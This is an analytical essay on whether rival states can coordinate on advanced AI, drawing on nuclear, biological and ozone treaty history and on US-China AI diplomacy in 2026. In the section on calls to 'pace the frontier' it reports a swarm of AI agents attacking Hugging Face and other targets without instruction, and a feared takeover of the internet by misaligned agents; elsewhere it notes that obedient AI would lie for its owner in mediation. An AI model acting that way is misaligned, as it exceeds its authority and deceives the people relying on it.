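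American actions fit this less well. The government has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, and has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A country that believed it was in a race for permanent domination would be unlikely to sell its opponent such chips. Rendall and colleagues also see nothing like the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made similar points about both countries. They noted that governments were putting relatively little money into the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between the two countries, and that developers published many of their best models for anyone to download.

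The main sceptic on China is the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose 2025 paper calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". He found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments showed a race to AGI. He concluded that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors may sincerely believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would like fewer rules and more public money. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies to past groups that had inside information and a selfish reason to exaggerate foreign threats.

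Having a selfish reason to say something doesn't make it false, and there is some evidence on the other side. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues mention that critics of a pause like to cite this example. It shows that at least one large Chinese company takes the goal seriously, but not that the Chinese government does, just as Zuckerberg's plans don't show what the White House wants.

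China could also be racing in secret, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anyone could hide the data centres. The lack of an obvious state project is therefore fairly good evidence that China is not racing, though it would be weaker if researchers found a way to build advanced AI with much less computing power.

On balance, the companies are racing. The American government talks as if it were racing but only sometimes acts like it, and the Chinese government probably isn't racing, at least not to superintelligence. This could change quickly, partly because of American rhetoric. A Chinese official who reads that Washington wants dominance has a reason to recommend a crash programme, which Americans would then take as proof that China had been racing all along.

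If China isn't racing, the United States has less reason to cut corners, because it could slow down without falling behind. But the danger of war wouldn't necessarily be lower. A government that ignored superintelligence until its rival had nearly built one would have no time to catch up, and bombing the data centres would be one of its few remaining options.

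## How divided states have handled dangerous technology before

Two of the argument's premises are that rivals with no authority above them cannot reliably make or keep bargains they would all prefer, and that such failures can be catastrophic. History offers a test of both. Since 1945 states have tried to agree on limits to atomic bombs, germ weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with very different results.

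### The plan to give up the bomb

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an official American study, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. The report expressed little confidence in inspections and policing, according to a history of the plan by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. The authority would also do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, an agency that only enforced rules wouldn't know enough to recognise new threats.

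President Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate at the United Nations. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties for cheating. He insisted that no country could use its veto to escape these penalties (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). The United States would keep its bombs for the time being but, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), promised to eliminate them once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one.

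Five days after Baruch presented the plan in June 1946, the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko replied with a proposal that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then work out controls.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have handed over its uranium and opened its territory while the Americans still had bombs, and it could have done little if a later president had refused to give them up. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without knowing whether Soviet scientists were secretly building some. Baruch's plan made this commitment problem harder by also removing the veto, which was the Soviet Union's main protection in a UN where it was usually outvoted.

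The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further.

The two sides may not have missed a bargain they would both have preferred. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which introduces documents from Stalin's files, notes that he launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up getting a bomb, and added that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his. This was a coordination failure if Stalin wanted a bomb only because Truman had one, but if he wanted one anyway, a better-drafted plan wouldn't have helped.

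*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and reports one explanation that fits either reading. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and a rival will rarely think such an offer is fair.

### An arms race, close calls and no nuclear war

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and by the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads. But the two superpowers learned to make agreements without any authority above them. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty limited the spread of the bomb. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. A 1987 treaty abolished a class of missiles and let each side's inspectors visit the other's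 bases.

Some of these bargains didn't last. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 missile treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the latter. The Cold War therefore shows that rivals can make useful agreements, though it also supports the claim that they can't reliably keep them.

The peace was also less secure than it looked. In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when they think someone nearly used nuclear weapons. *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (Lewis and Aghlani, 2016) recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis, four Soviet submarines near the American blockade had authority to launch a nuclear attack without asking Moscow. In 1979 American operators mistook a training tape for a real attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming missiles,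 and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. In 1995 Russia mistook a research rocket for a missile.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world was lucky, and that people prevented disaster several times by ignoring procedure. But catching a false alarm can also show that the checks work. The number of incidents also depends on how they are defined. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and separately counts thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorised explosion.

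As a rough calculation, if each of these 13 incidents had independently had a 20% chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of getting through them all would have been only about 5%. If each had a 5% chance, the chance of getting through them all would have been 51%. So the typical incident probably did not come very close to nuclear use, but a 5% chance for each is consistent with what happened, and would amount to a risk of about 1.6% a year over the period.

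Escalating conflict is a listed cause in only five of the 13 cases. Most of the others were errors, but they are still relevant to an argument about rivalry. A faulty computer chip could bring a nuclear war closer only because two governments, each afraid of the other, kept missiles ready to fire.

### Why the ozone treaty worked and the germ weapons treaty didn't

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of states cooperating against a technological danger. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Every UN member eventually joined, and they have phased out nearly all the chemicals the treaty covers.

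The Montreal Protocol was designed to discourage countries from leaving the cuts in CFCs to others. It took effect only when countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined, so no country had to go first alone. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Poorer members got extra time, and later money, to switch to substitutes.

The bargain was also unusually easy. A few large companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the substitutes. The United States barely faced a coordination problem, because its officials calculated that cutting American use would prevent enough skin cancers to be worthwhile even if no other country made cuts.

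Cheating on the ban was possible but hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported from air sampling that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The CFC had been used to make cheap insulating foam, so no country had to fear for its survival while scientists looked for the source.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's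 president did not admit the leak until 1992.

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials apparently assumed it was lying. Without inspections, the United States had no way to show that it was telling the truth. In 2001 it rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it doubted that they would catch cheating, since the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

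| | Baruch Plan | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could others detect cheating?** | Only with deep access to each country | Hardly at all | Yes, from air samples |
| **What did it cost to comply?** | The bomb, or the hope of getting one | A weapon the United States had already given up | Moderate, with substitutes available |
| **What could a secret cheat gain?** | Possibly a nuclear monopoly | A hidden weapon | Some profit |
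| **How many had to agree?** | Mainly two rivals | Mainly two rivals, then everyone | A few large producers, then everyone |

The number of parties seems to have mattered least. Two superpowers failed to agree on nuclear disarmament, while almost two hundred countries later agreed to protect the ozone layer. One country's cheating could do little harm to the ozone layer, but a country that secretly kept nuclear bombs could have dominated all the others. Verification mattered most where a secret violation could threaten another country's survival. The failure of the Biological Weapons Convention also shows that a broken agreement needn't end in catastrophe, since the Soviet Union violated it but never started a biological war.

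### Whether arms races lead to war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that Wallace had split the two world wars into many separate pairs of countries, so those two wars supplied much of the evidence.

The sample was also drawn only from disputes, a problem that Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) set out to fix in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals have arms races. Ninety pairs are so frightened that they avoid disputes, ten have a dispute, and five of those go to war. A study that starts from disputes would find that half of the arms races led to war, although the true figure is 5%, because it leaves out the 90 cases where weapons may have kept the peace.

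Gibler and colleagues instead started with pairs of long-standing rivals, looked for arms races whether or not a dispute followed, and still found that arms races made disputes and wars more likely. This is better evidence, but it can't fully separate cause from effect, because governments also buy weapons when they expect a war. Nioutsikos, who has studied military build-ups between rivals, thinks the debate seems to have reached a stalemate. The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a direct war.

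The results justify treating an AI race as a warning sign, but they don't show that stopping the race would remove the hostility behind it.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has greatly declined over the centuries. Many people call the decades since the Second World War the "long peace". If states have become much less likely to fight great wars, 1914 and 1941 are poor guides to what they would do with AI.

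*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) examines 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. It classes the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as "large". There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the real dates of the wars but drew their sizes at random from the whole list, so the underlying danger never changed. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful as the long peace. The peace would have to continue at its present rate for about another hundred years before anyone could confidently rule out luck.

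Detecting a change in the danger of war takes so long because wars vary enormously in size. Clauset compares them to an imaginary America where heights vary just as much but the average is the same as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone could walk past short people for a very long time and learn almost nothing about the giant. If the danger hasn't changed, the chance of a war that kills at least as many soldiers as the Second World War is 43% per century.

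The political scientist Bear Braumoeller also found no long-term decline in war, apart from a drop in how often states started conflicts after the Cold War. The Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019) reports his estimate that, with 50 wars per century, there is a 13% chance that one of them will kill over 1% of the world's population in battle. Braumoeller also found that groups of states that share an international order mostly keep the peace among themselves but are more likely to fight outsiders. If this pattern holds, a world divided between an American and a Chinese bloc would be mostly peaceful within each bloc but would face a greater risk of war between them.

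Spagat, who defends Pinker, replies that Braumoeller's failure to find a change doesn't prove there wasn't one. He also objects that Braumoeller extends the pattern to wars a hundred or even a thousand times larger than any in the data. Other statisticians do find a change. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) identified 1950 as the most likely point at which wars became less deadly. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) used a method that didn't assume any particular number of changes, and found shifts around 1910 and 1950, and also in the 1830s and 1994.

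Two quite different methods date the change to 1950, so wars probably did become smaller around then. But nuclear weapons were also new at the time. They may have made large wars rarer by making great powers more careful, while making the worst possible war much worse. A list of wars that contains no nuclear exchange can't show how those two effects balance.

*Only the Dead and the Future of War* (Reiter, 2020) ends hopefully because states had not fought a war with each other for 17 years, with Russia's conflict with Ukraine as an arguable exception. Since then, conflicts between states have increased, from two in 2023 to eight in 2025, the most since Uppsala University's records began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* (2026) mentions fighting between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Uppsala counts conflicts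 with at least 25 deaths a year, whereas Clauset's wars had at least 1,000, so the figures don't mean there were eight new wars, but they do show that states still fight each other.

### How small yearly risks add up

A risk that sounds tolerable for one year can become large over a lifetime. The formula is the one for many holders of AI who might each make a harmful mistake, with years in place of holders:

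| Chance each year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 40% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 87% |

Clauset's 43% per century is about 0.56% a year, and Braumoeller's 13% is about 0.14%, though for a different size of war. Neither is an estimate of the risk of nuclear war, but they show that yearly risks below 1% deserve attention.

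Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack make a yearly risk of 5% hard to believe, but they are much less useful for distinguishing between small risks. The chance of getting through 81 years without an attack is 92% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 44% if it is 1%. Someone who thought those two risks equally likely in 1945 should now be only 68% confident in the lower one, although the difference matters a great deal for the next century.

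The record also calls for caution because a nuclear war that killed nearly everyone would have left hardly anybody to study it. People who look back will therefore tend to find that their own civilisation survived. This matters much less for a limited nuclear war, which would have left many people to study the record.

The table uses a constant annual risk, which makes a catastrophe almost certain eventually. If the risk instead began at 1% a year and halved every decade, the total chance of a catastrophe would never exceed about 18%, so a world that keeps making itself safer can survive a dangerous period.

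### Whether past societies collapsed because they were divided

Large unified empires seem to have collapsed sooner than smaller rival states, which suggests that division was not the main cause of collapse. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025) uses a database of over 300 states from the past 5,000 years. Their average lifespan was 326 years, but empires that covered more than a million square kilometres lasted only 155 years on average.

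This is only weak evidence against the idea that concentrating power makes a society safe. A dynasty can fall while farming, trade and cities carry on under its successor, and Kemp stresses that most states ended without their society collapsing. An empire might also be short-lived because it grew by rapid conquest rather than because it was large.

Individual cases give mixed evidence on whether division protects against collapse. Around 1200 BC, a network of rival but closely connected states in the eastern Mediterranean fell apart within a century, so having many governments didn't protect them. But when the western Roman Empire broke up, the eastern half didn't fall with it and lasted for roughly another thousand years. Kemp mainly suspects inequality, rather than division or size, and the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025) summarises his view that it plays a pivotal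 role.

Collapse wasn't always bad for ordinary people. Kemp reports that infant mortality in Somalia dropped by 24% within about a decade of the dictatorship's fall in 1991. But Somalis could still trade with functioning countries, which wouldn't be possible after a worldwide collapse.

Kemp also comes close to stating the coordination argument. He calls technical fixes such as controllable AI "useful yet short-termist", and argues that humanity is doomed in the long term unless it deals with whatever drives arms races. His example is that cutting nuclear stockpiles by around 80% didn't stop new races over algorithms and drones. The warning is fair, but a fix that gives people several more decades may be very valuable if they use the time well.

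### How AI compares

AI combines some of the worst features of the earlier cases. As with the bomb, governments may believe that a country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking an agreement. As with germ weapons, the same equipment has peaceful and military uses. And inspectors can't detect a forbidden training run by sampling the air, as they can with some nuclear tests.

Hatz finds that researchers repeatedly mention other differences between AI and earlier technologies. AI is useful throughout the economy, so countries would lose far more by giving it up than by giving up a weapon or a refrigerant. Private companies build it, whereas governments controlled the early atomic programmes. There has also been no event like Hiroshima to convince everyone of the danger, and the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even after Hiroshima.

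Some differences are more hopeful. AI depends on advanced chips that only a few companies can make, much as a few companies once made most CFCs. An agreement could also limit particular uses of AI, so states could comply without giving up the whole technology. Secrets also tend to leak. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its strict security, which suggests that a leader in AI would have trouble staying far ahead. Bargaining theory implies that a smaller lead would give the leader's rival less reason to attack.

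Time may be the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI. The superpowers took 27 years after Hiroshima to agree on the first limits to their long-range missiles, and they survived several of the worst near misses in that time. If AI shifts the balance of power within a few years, governments will have to reach their first serious agreement much faster, and with less experience of the dangers of not having one.

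## How divided the governance of AI is in 2026

The argument's second premise is that the holders of advanced AI are rivals with no common authority over them. The United States and China have no such authority over them, and there is no prospect of one. Rivalry can be more or less intense, though, and in 2026 the two governments set up official talks about AI. Nothing they have announced so far limits what either can build.

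### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the first meeting, in Beijing, produced few major new deals and did not change the strategic competition between their countries. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, suggested that Xi wanted to buy time and prevent new American tariffs and export controls.

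AI became a formal subject between China and the US in September. Officials discussed it during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and Xi then visited Washington. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the results of the visit, which include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

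*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House's announcement of the same talks as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "AI" and ordered the federal government to use "Super Intelligence" instead, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about machines far more capable than people.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he wanted the two countries to share testing methods and warn each other directly about serious incidents. The plans include no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that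 neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The channel would be most useful if a model escaped its owner's control. It would help less in a crisis between systems that obey their owners, because a rival may dismiss even a true warning as an excuse. The military memorandum is more relevant to such a crisis, if the two sides conclude it and then answer each other's calls.

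After the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Taken literally, this goes much further than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons, and would apply to patrol drones at sea. But being "involved" doesn't require careful review, so an officer who approves a thousand targets an hour would still qualify.

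### How trade threats take the place of a court

Export controls give a better idea of how far the two countries trust each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models (the learned numbers that make a model work). In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on global AI governance, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman writes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the new rule and moved to rescind it, but kept the chip controls and adapted them.

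China has similar leverage. In 2025 it answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In November of that year, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) announced that China had promised to "effectively eliminate" these controls and stop retaliating against American chip makers. Ten months later, the two governments were still working on returning rare earth shipments to "appropriate levels", according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and they extended their trade truce by only two months. So the deal survived, though China seems to have kept its promise only partly, at least in Washington's view.

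On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public, and foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet. The newsletter ChinaTalk reported that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

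Threats like these can partly take the place of a court in enforcing agreements. China can cut off rare earths if the United States breaks a trade deal, and the United States can cut off chips if China does. Rivals can therefore still make some bargains despite fragmentation. Trade deals are easier to enforce this way because a broken promise costs money but doesn't threaten either country's survival, and the injured side will still be able to retaliate next year. A rapid AI takeoff could remove both advantages. Each country is also trying to make the other's threats useless, China by making its own chips and the United States by finding rare earths elsewhere.

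### Arms control and the United Nations

Nuclear arms control has weakened just as AI has given states new reasons to want it. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and China was never a party.

The end of the limits could ease or worsen the fear of a disarming strike. A country worried about its submarines can now build more launchers, which makes such a strike harder, but it also has less reliable information about what its rival is building. If governments want to agree not to use AI to track each other's missile submarines, they will have no working treaty to add that promise to.

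States have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. Chesterman describes the progress as halting at best, partly because the experts couldn't agree on what counts as a "lethal autonomous weapon system" or "meaningful human control". States that were more able to use such weapons also tended to be less willing to accept even voluntary commitments.

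On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

The UN's newest AI bodies can only advise. In 2024 its members agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI policy. The panel first met in July 2026. Chesterman, who was the principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, writes that states had neither the desire nor the money for anything more ambitious. In the same agreement, states promised to keep their own technology laws in line with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. The panel could still be useful if it gave rival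 governments a shared account of what AI can do.

China has been building a separate network. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that a year later, at a conference in that city, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South. The UN had estimated in 2024 that more than a hundred states belonged to none of the seven most important international AI initiatives, and that only the G7 members belonged to all of them.

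### The call to "pace the frontier"

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a collective slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons, both about loss of control rather than war between states. First, AI had been improving much faster since about that summer because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

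Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

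Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

The steps get harder as the available authority gets weaker. A company can give evaluators access without anyone's permission. Companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law, but Congress could change that law. An agreement between the United States and China is harder still, because no legislature has authority over both governments.

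Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both supported the call to slow frontier AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports their support but asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. A leader gains from a slowdown that preserves its lead. Altman and Musk had less to gain from preserving Anthropic's lead and supported the idea anyway, but a public endorsement is easy to give and isn't an agreement to slow down. Policymakers' reactions were mixed, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

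Washington's main response was the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The accord supports something like the first step of Amodei's plan but leaves out the slowdown.

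Beijing hasn't promised to slow down either. At the September summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a March paper from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China would resist a binding agreement partly because it can't accept inspections that let outsiders see confidential model weights and training processes.

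Amodei's plan would also leave China behind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) supports coordination with China on safety but wants the United States to keep its export controls. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Beijing could see this as another Baruch Plan. For Washington, giving up the chip controls would mean trading a real advantage for a promise it couldn't check. Both governments could take the danger seriously and still refuse the other's terms.

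### Whether many overlapping bodies are a defect

Scholars of global governance disagree about whether it is bad to have so many bodies making rules for AI. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and divided governance in a 2020 paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* One central organisation might have more political weight than a dozen small ones, and poor countries might find it easier to take part because they could send their few specialists to one set of meetings.

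When responsibility is split among many bodies, some dangers may be covered by none of them. Governments can also go forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the body most likely to give them the answer they want. In the 1980s, the United States and other rich countries moved negotiations over patents and copyright from a UN agency, where poorer countries could outvote them, to trade talks, where they could offer or refuse access to their markets. They won much stronger protection for their companies. Forum shopping can also weaken standards if the bodies compete for members by asking less of them.

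But central organisations take years to create and are hard to change. Rules that nearly every country has to agree to may be weak. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought a well-designed central body could be worth having, but warned that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. A treaty on AI written in 2020 would probably have included little about agents that can break into computers.

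Other scholars see advantages in having many bodies. Different bodies can try different rules and learn from each other, and one failure doesn't bring down the whole system. These scholars write about "regime complexes", in which several institutions have overlapping responsibilities, and "polycentric governance", in which many centres of authority make decisions. Maas develops these ideas in *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, the 2025 book that Chesterman reviewed.

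Chesterman likes that the book doesn't offer a single blueprint, but considers its account of international efforts "very glass-half full". His main objection is to the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in the book. Saying that we need better governance doesn't explain why anyone with power would create it. States control markets and chips, while companies decide what to build and when to release it. These actors may have little reason to work towards the same end.

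Experimenting with different rules works well when mistakes are small and easy to see. If ten countries have different rules for AI that gives medical advice, they can compare how their patients do. That doesn't work for AI that could design a pandemic virus, because one careless country could be enough to cause a pandemic. Having many overlapping governance bodies may therefore be best for most uses of AI, but a few of the most dangerous uses need a common minimum standard.

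### Scattered rules and scattered power

In this debate, "fragmentation" mostly means that many bodies make the rules. In the coordination argument, it means that no higher body can bind the people who hold the power. A world can have either problem without the other:

| | One main body makes the rules | Many bodies make the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **A common authority can bind the holders** | Air safety within one country | American banking, with several regulators under one Congress |
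| **No authority can bind the holders** | Nuclear inspections, with one international agency but nine nuclear-armed states | AI in 2026 |

The coordination argument requires only that power be scattered, not that rules be. If every country joined a single AI organisation with one clear rulebook, but A and B could both ignore it, B would have as much reason as before to bomb A's data centres. The hundred or so states that belong to no AI initiative are therefore weak evidence for the second premise, since most of them couldn't start or prevent a war over AI. Scattered rules still matter indirectly, because they make it easier for dangerous models to spread and harder for rivals to find a forum they both trust.

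Very few actors hold power over AI. Chatham House notes that the United States and China together spend more on AI than the rest of the world. Chesterman adds that a handful of people run the few companies that control the most important computing, cloud services and models. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a rule, they could probably impose it on almost everyone who now builds the strongest AI. This makes the present division less hopeless than the one Seth Herd describes, in which many actors hold power, although open models could change that.

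The premise of divided governance fits states better than companies. Chatham House argues that regulators lack the money, skills and legal powers to judge what companies are doing. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which is less than the big private laboratories spend in a week. But a government can choose to fix this weakness. The American government already decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, and the Trump administration has arranged for officials to examine advanced models before release, though companies take part voluntarily. Washington could make such checks compulsory for American companies, but it can't impose them on the Chinese government.

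### Whether agreement needs a crisis

In March 2026 Chatham House argued that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too great to ignore. In a crisis, leaders must decide quickly, opponents find it harder to block action, and cooperation starts to look like a solution. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks.

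Chesterman writes more bluntly that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". He argues that there would have been no League of Nations without the First World War and no United Nations without the Second. He cites the Montreal Protocol as an example of swift action, but doubts that governments will do the same for AI, because they don't agree about the problem and are less willing to act together.

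These examples show that crises can lead to agreements, but they leave out the crises that didn't. The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work only in 1957, with no power over the superpowers' bombs. The League of Nations didn't prevent another world war. The Cuban missile crisis is a better example, because within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct line between their capitals and agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear test.

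The events of 2026 fit a moderate version of the claim. The White House accord followed what Basu calls "the most alarming run" of AI safety failures yet, and the alert channel with China came in the same month. A fairly small crisis may therefore have helped produce these two small agreements. Chatham House had written in March that competition between the two powers had stalled discussions on global AI governance, but it allowed for limited cooperation on narrow issues, of which the alert channel is an example.

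How rivals respond to a crisis probably also depends on its cause. RAND's exercise suggested that losing control of an AI gives them a common enemy. If obedient AI systems clash instead, each country has a new reason to fear the other and might arm faster.

Waiting for a crisis also risks a catastrophe coming before any warning. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of an AI crisis that frightens governments without causing a catastrophe, and a 1% chance of a catastrophic war. The warning crisis would come first about five times in six. But if only half of such warnings led to an agreement that prevented war, war would come before an effective agreement about 29% of the time.

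Chatham House warns that crises don't reliably produce good governance, and that the result depends heavily on what institutions and technical experts have prepared beforehand. Frightened leaders are likely to adopt whatever plan is ready. Diplomats can draft treaties before there is any prospect of signing them, and engineers can start building the tools to check whether countries comply.

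## Whether binding agreements or a single world authority would be safer

B bombed A's data centres because it couldn't see inside them, knew of no deal it could rely on, and had nobody to enforce A's promise once A became stronger. Obedient AI causes this danger but might also remove it by helping with all three problems. That possibility is the strongest reply to the claim that rivals can't reliably make or keep bargains.

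### How AI could help rivals agree

Inspections are hard to arrange partly because inspectors learn too much. If A and B are rivals, A won't let B's engineers into its data centres, because they would learn how A's best models work. An AI inspector could instead read every record inside a sealed building and report only "complied" or "cheated", and A could then erase the inspector in front of witnesses. Ten years of monthly inspections would give B 120 yes-or-no answers, about as much information as 15 typed characters.

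The short verdict protects A's secrets, but B has to be sure that A hasn't tampered with the inspector or shown it false records. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest point out that a rival would need to check both that the AI systems it knows about can't or won't do the forbidden thing and that there are no secret systems. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking chips across a whole country. Even a good result may not stay valid for long, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals.

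AI could also mediate by taking each government's confidential list of what it wants and finding a package that neither had thought of, such as a ban on tracking submarines in exchange for access to chips. But obedient AI will also lie for its owner. If two rivals are dividing $100 and each would accept $31, but each orders its AI to insist on $60, the mediator will report that no deal exists. Mediation would help most when leaders have overlooked a workable peace, but it wouldn't make one government trust another's promise.

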